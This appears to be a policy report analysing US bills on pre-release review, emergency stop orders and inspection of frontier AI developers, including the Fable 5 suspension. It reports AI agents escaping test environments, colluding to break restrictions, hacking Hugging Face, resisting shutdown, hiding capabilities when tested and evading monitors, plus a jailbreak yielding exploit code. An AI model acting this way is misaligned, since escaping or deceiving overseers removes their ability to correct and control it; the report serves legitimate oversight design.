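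The agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. The summary leaves the agency to decide most of what the review would involve, including how long it would take and what a model must do to pass.

The bill permanently bans superintelligence, so a model in that category could never pass review. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Someone could argue that the best current models already do this. The criteria that Crowell & Moring list, such as resisting a shutdown, are narrower. The wording could decide whether the ban applies to products already on sale or only to hypothetical future systems.

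The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI said last year that it would "halt further development" if its technology outran its ability to operate it safely, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he proposed gaining that time through coordination between companies and governments rather than a unilateral halt.

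If officials did nothing, developers could release their models under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, but the pause would continue under Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A president hostile to the AI industry could prolong the pause by not nominating anyone to run the agency.

### One model under four procedures

Suppose a developer plans an imaginary model called Heron. Training takes 3 × 10^26 operations and runs from 1 March to 1 June 2027. The company's staff start using Heron on 1 June, selected partners get it on 1 July and the public on 1 August. Suppose also that all three bills became law on 1 February, and that the NSA and the Energy Department are ready by June. The developer submits Heron for review the day training ends.

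The table shows when the public could first use Heron.

| Procedure | Review finds no serious danger | Review finds a serious danger | Officials do not finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | 1 August 2027 | 1 August 2027, unless the developer chooses to wait | 1 August 2027 |
| American AI Security Act | 1 August 2027 | 21 August 2027, if repairs take three weeks | 1 August 2027 |
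| S. 2938 | 1 August 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 August 2027, or later if release during testing is a violation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | After 1 July 2028, if the agency takes a year to set up | After the agency has supervised the danger's removal; never if Heron is superintelligent | No fixed date |

Under the order, the 30 days of access fit exactly between the end of training and the release to partners, so the review causes no delay. A review under the American AI Security Act would also cause no delay if it ended after 30 days. With the extension, the NSA has until 31 July. If it recommends on that day that Heron refuse to write attack code for hospital systems, and the developer needs three weeks to comply, the public release is delayed until 21 August.

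If the developer waited until 15 July to submit the model, a full 60-day review would last until 13 September. If the regulations treat access for selected partners as a "release", the extension would delay those partners by 30 days even if the NSA found nothing. A major update to Heron on 1 October could need its own review, which might run until 30 November.

S. 2938 would give officials the most material to review but the least control over the release date. The Energy Department could have Heron's weights in June and finish its report in September, a month after the public started using the model. A developer that refused to hand over the weights and released Heron anyway would owe at least $31 million for August alone. That is far more than California's maximum fine for one violation, but a company with billions in revenue might still pay it to stay ahead of a rival.

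The Sanders-Casar pause would begin on 1 February, so Heron's training could not start in March. How long the developer would have to wait is a guess, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a useful comparison. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage rule only in January 2013. If the AI agency had its rules and reviews ready within a year, training could start on 1 February 2028. On the developer's own schedule, Heron would then be released on 1 July, eleven months late, not counting time for the review. If the agency took as long as the bureau took to issue its mortgage rule, training could not start until the second half of 2029.

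### Danger before release

A review that begins when a company is ready to release a model may begin too late, because it can't prevent an escape during the developer's earlier tests. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the Hugging Face breach and the escapes of Anthropic's models began in test environments. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

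The company would use Heron internally for two months before releasing it to the public. A release review could even lengthen that period, because a developer waiting for approval has a strong incentive to use the model for its own research.

Some of the bills deal with this problem better than others. S. 2938 defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment doesn't cover internal use. But the duty it places on developers to take part in the programme doesn't depend on deployment, and its definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could therefore probably demand Heron's weights on 1 June even if the company never planned to sell the model, but the department could not order the company's staff to stop using it. The American AI Security Act deals with the problem less well, since its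 reviews come before release or the deployment of a modified version. The Sanders-Casar bill deals with it most fully, because its pause covers training and its agency would monitor models throughout.

Supporters of release review can reasonably reply that many dangers depend on who has access. A criminal or a foreign government usually can't use Heron to plan an attack until the developer offers it to outsiders, and nobody can recall published weights. The objection shows that Congress would need another power to cover training and internal use, but it is a poor reason to drop the check at release.

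### What a month of testing can show

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, and reviewers run 10,000 tests that resemble ordinary use. The chance that they never see the behaviour is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. At 10 million uses a day, the released model would do this about 100 times a day.

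Good testers do better than random sampling because they deliberately look for problems. S. 2938 would require them to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that they expect in the real world. But users may find new techniques after the review, or connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. The bill's definition of "scheming behavior" includes a model hiding its true capabilities, and if a model did this successfully, its test results would look good.

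Agents make the review slower. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents can complete tasks that would take human experts days. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports his warning that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter was talking about supervision in general, but reviewers with a 30-day limit would have the same difficulty, because they could run thousands of agents at once and still not have time to read what the agents did.

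The best reply is that a review can be useful without proving that a model is safe. The NSA would be asking the fairly narrow question of whether a model gives serious help with a cyberattack or a weapon. If Heron can break into a copy of a hospital's network in a week of testing, the public benefits from finding out before release, even without a complete theory of the model's behaviour. Reviewers could also build on the developer's own safety tests.

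This reply works only if officials don't treat a completed review as a certificate. A company could advertise that its model had "passed" an NSA review, and a customer might then take fewer precautions. The results should probably come with a list of what the reviewers tested and for how long, though that list would be awkward to publish if the review were classified.

### Is compulsory approval a prior restraint?

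A prior restraint is a government order or rule that prevents someone from speaking or publishing, rather than penalizing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If a model's code and weights count as speech, a law that requires a developer to get official approval before publishing them may be unconstitutional.

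The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before posting encryption code online. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, in part because officials had wide discretion over licences and no firm deadline for deciding on them. The appeals court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore not binding, though a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

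The government could reply that it is regulating what a model does. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A review of whether Heron can break into a power station fits that reasoning quite well, though a review of whether its political answers are acceptable would not.

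The objection is therefore strongest when a developer wants to publish weights, which people can study and build on much as they do with source code. It is weaker when a company sells access to a model on its own machines, since the government can more easily describe the review as regulating a service. A pause on training is even further from speech because the developer has not yet published anything, although a court might still object if the law stopped a researcher from creating something in order to publish it.

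Procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short fixed period and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film. The American AI Security Act already sets a fixed period, and allowing release after a missed deadline would make it easier to defend. S. 2938 has neither a deadline nor a route of appeal, so any power the department has to make developers wait would be vulnerable to legal challenge. The Sanders-Casar pause has no end date. Congress could make the Gottheimer bill easier to defend by requiring the NSA to ask a judge for permission to hold a model for longer than 60 days.

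## How would an order to stop a model work?

The US government has issued something close to a stop order only once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law in a way that took two Anthropic models offline for more than two weeks. In July, members of the House introduced two bills that would create a dedicated procedure for stop orders.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access by any foreign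 national, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if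 the result is right, the order withdrew a model over a capability that anyone could get from other models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them altogether, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

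In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised officials expanded early access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It is unclear whether Commerce required any of these promises. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the first version justified an emergency.

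### Was access to Fable an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal website. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls June's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

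According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

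A more basic problem is that Fable users send prompts and receive answers, but never get the model's weights. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Commerce said in 2016 that potential access isn't a release. The department's best reply is probably that users could distill the model, which means training a rival on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard essay expresses doubt that this would be enough. The same rules exempt machine-readable code from the provision on foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, as calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". One company sued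 on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether they had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade them to lift the restriction. Five weeks later, one signer, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act and another, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

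### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

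- The model gives someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

It is unclear how Fable would have fared under this test. Anthropic could have argued that Fable's help was "publicly available" because other models offered the same. But the bill separately exempts public information only if it comes from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so the availability of the same help from other models might not be enough.

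The word "imminent" restricts the emergency power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself could be a long way off. Read literally, this covers a model that might help someone build a weapon next year. A court might read it more narrowly, because the section is about emergencies. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the threshold for severity is high, since the power applies only to dangers on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

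Suppose the Secretary serves an order on 1 June 2027. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Before serving the order, the Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order takes effect on 1 June. It needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days, until 16 July.
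3. By 4 June, the Secretary sends a copy of the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees.
4. The developer has until 11 June to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. Commerce must show the developer the information it relied on, and it bears the burden of demonstrating that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
5. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a written finding with its factual basis, and a technical assessment if Commerce has published relevant test methods.
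6. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a fresh finding on the current facts each time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

The deadlines put pressure on Commerce to act quickly. If the developer requests a hearing on 1 June and the Secretary rules against it on 1 July, the provisional order lapses on 8 July, so Commerce has to issue the final order within that week. If the Secretary never rules on the request, the provisional order lapses after 45 days, and Commerce can't issue another one without materially different facts.

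The hearing itself is less favourable to the developer, because the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and "adequate evidence" is an undefined and probably fairly low standard. No court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. June's restrictions lasted 18 days. Under section 8, a provisional order of that length would have ended before a judge could examine the evidence for it, and Commerce would not have had to publish the order.

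Section 8 improves on the June letter in other ways. Each order must state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The developer can apply to have the order withdrawn and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary can also restrict only certain users or purposes, or suspend a model only while a safeguard is missing. An order could therefore work as an instruction to repair the model, for example by barring outside access until the developer installs a better filter.

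Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would also be a crime.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But whether this rule applies would depend on the government's reasons. If Commerce sent another export letter about foreign military intelligence, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real motive.

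Informal pressure is even harder to police. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The clause might cover such a request, since it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, but a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue over it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

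The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to build the means of stopping a model before anyone needs it. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write the rules. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure as well.

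The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if a model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals something from a monitoring system, unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, even if nobody is harmed. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the incident must already have happened, so the department might have to wait even if a test suggested that a model would attack a power grid next week.

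Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, compared with the 24 hours California allows in the most urgent cases. Fifteen days is a long time for an emergency power that depends on officials knowing what happened.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
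| Warning to the developer | Yes, unless the danger is too close | None in the bill |
| Length of the order | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Appeal within the department | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 | Request within 48 hours, decision within 5 days |
| Effect if officials miss that deadline | Order lapses by day 45 | Order stands |
| Review in court | Only after a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
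| Maximum daily fine for defiance | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

Under Lieu's bill, a developer would appear before a judge sooner, but a shutdown could continue after the danger has passed, because the bill sets no expiry date for the order and doesn't require anyone to lift it. A company that broke the bill's other rules, for example by failing to maintain a means of shutdown, would face fines of up to $2 million a day.

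The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other law from authorising a stop on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both as written, Homeland Security could probably still respond to a smaller incident, but its authority would be weakest in the most serious cases.

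### A breach that begins inside a test

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass his bill this year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, the hack that prompted it. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation" (quoted in Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

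The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agent got out. OpenAI could reply that the agent was still trying to complete its assigned test, and that the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to stay in a controlled environment. Either reading seems possible.

A second problem is that the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned $500 million from it the year before. Roll Call reports that the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased model, so the department might have had power over only part of the agent. The revenue test, read strictly, would also exempt most new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill would not cover the company for that model until 2028. The department might avoid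 this by treating successive versions of a product as one technology.

It could also rewrite the definitions of covered companies and technology, which the bill requires it to update every year. But the bill doesn't authorize it to change the definition of an incident, so Congress itself would probably have to remove the exemption for tests.

Some exemption makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they might test less if every simulated refusal to shut down could lead to a government order. Congress could still protect this testing by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

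The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this gap because its orders can cover development and internal use. But to stop the model behind the Hugging Face attack, Commerce would have had to argue that similar behaviour could plausibly cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. It has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The draft is private, but a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes its main terms. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it. The draft bars all other federal agencies from suspending a model.

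The harm would have to be on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and the government would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and close. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer. The FRONTIER Act's longer list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused harm on the required scale. The government could still use the power, because the test concerns future risk, but it would have few past cases to use as evidence.

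A company that has just lost its best product under a 90-minute deadline has good reason to want a judge involved, but it also benefits if orders are hard to get. The draft would probably have prevented June's order, because Commerce would have had to explain to a judge why vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find posed a billion-dollar danger.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third approach on 19 November. Their SAFE AI Act, which shares its short name with Senator Warner's proposal, would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In the announcement, the sponsors promise due process but don't mention a separate power to order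 corrections. Such a power would be useful because many dangerous models need repair more than a shutdown. The sponsors are still taking advice on the bill's text.

### What an order can reach

Fable was fairly easy to stop because Anthropic could remove it from its own services the same evening, and customers had no copy they could keep using.

Stopping a model is a little harder when it also runs on other companies' machines. Amazon also offered Fable through its Bedrock service, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, according to AWS (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knows of an order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer, which probably includes a cloud company selling the model. Many customers also build models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for tools and automated workflows that might still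 be sending requests to Fable. A sudden shutdown could therefore break a hospital's or a bank's software even if no one there chose to use the model directly.

A ban on internal use would be difficult to check, since a developer could keep running a model on its own computers without any customer noticing. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to verify compliance through audits, computer records or on-site inspections. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains no inspection power, so Commerce would depend on the bill's licensed auditors, whistleblowers or the developer's word. A complete ban on internal use could also stop the developer from studying the fault, so a better order would probably let a small team keep running the model on isolated machines.

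Copies of the weights held elsewhere are a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act binds a developer's affiliates and successors, and covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape an order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. But an order wouldn't stop a thief who had taken the weights, or a model that had copied itself to someone else's server. Officials would then need police, hosting companies and foreign governments to find the copies and switch them off.

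If the weights are already public, an order can do little more than stop the developer from hosting the model or distributing more copies. A stranger who has already downloaded the weights isn't acting in concert with the developer, so the order would probably not bind that person, even though the bill says it applies to modified versions of the model. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limit, because a company can't maintain a switch for computers it doesn't control.

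### Speed and due process

The case for stopping a model before a hearing is that leaving a dangerous one running could kill people, while stopping a safe one for a few days costs the developer money and inconveniences its customers. American law already accepts this reasoning in other emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that city officials could, without a prior hearing, seize and destroy food they believed was unfit to eat, because the owner could sue afterwards.

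But the June case shows that acting quickly can lead to a poor decision. If Commerce had asked Anthropic for a response before sending the letter, it might have learned that weaker models could do the same things. The order also harmed security by taking Mythos away from partners who were using it to find and fix security flaws.

Other steps often take longer than the legal procedure. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, so waiting another day for a judge would have made little difference. Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks, even without hearing the other side. Anthropic's approach might therefore be fast enough in most cases. It would be riskier if an attack were already under way and the developer refused to act, or if the evidence were so technical that a judge hesitated.

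Letting the Secretary act first seems reasonable for those cases, but 45 days is a long time to keep a developer out of court. A model that earns $10 billion a year would lose about $1.2 billion over 45 days, compared with about $190 million in a week. The delay would also make the power more attractive to an administration that wanted to punish a company. Congress could let the provisional order take effect immediately and require Commerce to defend it before a judge within seven days. Officials could still act almost as quickly, and they would know from the start that a judge would examine their evidence.

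## Who would look inside the developers, and with what access?

To defend a stop order in court, the Commerce Department would need evidence from inside the company. Government inspectors could gather it, as they do at nuclear plants and large banks. Congress could also leave the work to licensed private auditors or to the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have started to admit voluntarily.

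### What there is to see

A supervisor would want to see at least six things, and none of them is enough alone.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model, ideally also without its safeguards | Dangerous skills and weak safeguards | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| The developer's test results | What the company knew, and whether its conclusions follow | Tests that it never ran or left out |
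| Training records, including data, code and saved versions | Whether training rewarded deception, and when a problem first appeared | How the finished model will behave with new tools and users |
| Security arrangements | Whether a thief could copy the weights or a model could get out | Weaknesses that the inspectors' own attacks don't find |
| Logs of internal use | What models actually did inside the company | Anything outside the logs, or lost in their volume |
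| Staff | Doubts, shortcuts and where to look next | What no employee noticed or dares to mention |

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a supervisor should compare test results with logs of ordinary use.

Outside testers usually start with the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. That access was fairly generous, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

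A developer's own documents can also reveal problems. In February, Anthropic judged that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this judgment, partly because of the survey's small size and the framing of its questions. A careful reader could find such problems without access to the model, although a weak argument doesn't prove that the model was dangerous.

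Logs are harder to use because there are so many of them. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to have AI agents do much of the reading. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

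A supervisor probably learns more about a system's security by attacking it than by reading about it. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found a number of new weaknesses. A METR employee had earlier found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in the same way. Neither exercise can show how many weaknesses remain.

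### Government inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It has long kept at least two at each operating plant. They are federal employees with an office on site, and the NRC moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. On a typical day, they read the operators' logs, attend planning meetings, walk through the plant and watch workers test or repair safety equipment. If they find a problem, the NRC rates its seriousness and can order repairs or a shutdown.

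The NRC's long-standing rules entitle inspectors to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff are not allowed to warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

Large banks have many more inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. By law, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Examiners follow particular risks, such as those from lending or trading, throughout the year, and the OCC sends the bank confidential findings that list problems to fix. A senior examiner who leaves the government can't work for that bank for a year.

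Inspectors who work on site every day can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. NRC inspectors had been working at the plant while the hole grew. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left information about these trades out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up when some reports didn't arrive.

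Much of the routine would carry over to an AI company. Inspectors could sit near the teams that train and test models, read internal incident reports, attend the meetings that decide whether a training run continues, and turn up unannounced. A resident inspector might not have noticed July's escape before OpenAI did, but would probably have learned of it the same day.

The standards would carry over less well. A reactor's licence sets limits on things like temperature and pressure, so an inspector can check a gauge against them. Nobody has agreed on a limit for how often an AI model may try to get around its monitoring. An AI company's chips are also spread across several data centres, so it would make more sense to station inspectors with the staff and records.

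Two inspectors may be enough for a plant whose design rarely changes, but they would be far too few for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Placing a team the size of the OCC's at each of five developers would take 325 people.

### Licensed auditors under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give most inspection work to private IVOs. Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to hire one. That is a company that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

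An IVO would also judge whether the framework and the developer's safety measures are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to weigh, say, faster medical research against the chance of a mass-casualty attack, a choice most people would expect elected officials to make.

The IVO could ask for unredacted records, systems, staff and anything else it reasonably needs, including information on internal use. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its business secrets. The IVO would have to report any significant limits on its access. The Office of Rep. Trahan says this access would be available "at any time", but the bill provides for "timely access upon request", which leaves room for delay.

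Suppose an IVO finishes a report on 1 June 2029:

1. The IVO sends the report to Commerce and the developer on the same day. It must do this at least every six months.
2. By 15 June, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. By 1 July, the developer sends Commerce a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

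If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start only when the IVO makes its determination, so a nervous auditor could avoid the deadline by continuing to investigate.

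A developer that failed to hire an IVO, refused it access or skipped a required response would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. Failing to follow the IVO's recommendations is apparently not listed as a violation, so a developer could explain why it disagreed and carry on unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. Commerce might be able to close this gap, because the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

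The bill gives auditors a good reason to record problems. An IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a disaster could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so they could not sue one that was merely careless.

This system would also be slow to start. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, Commerce would have until 31 July to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first IVO three months later, the largest developers would have until the end of October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029.

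### California's laws on AI auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO. A company might still hire one to protect itself in court, because an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

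Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not have a financial interest that would compromise their independence, check their own work, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible position in the audited area at that company in the previous 12 months. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

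Auditors must give their reports to the companies they audit, but the law doesn't require them to send the state a copy. The agency publishes what auditors declare about their methods and can remove them for violations, but it apparently doesn't test their competence before registering them. The agency estimated that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

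The two laws could help build a profession of AI auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use an auditor, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop California from adding that requirement.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's offices and systems. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

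Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

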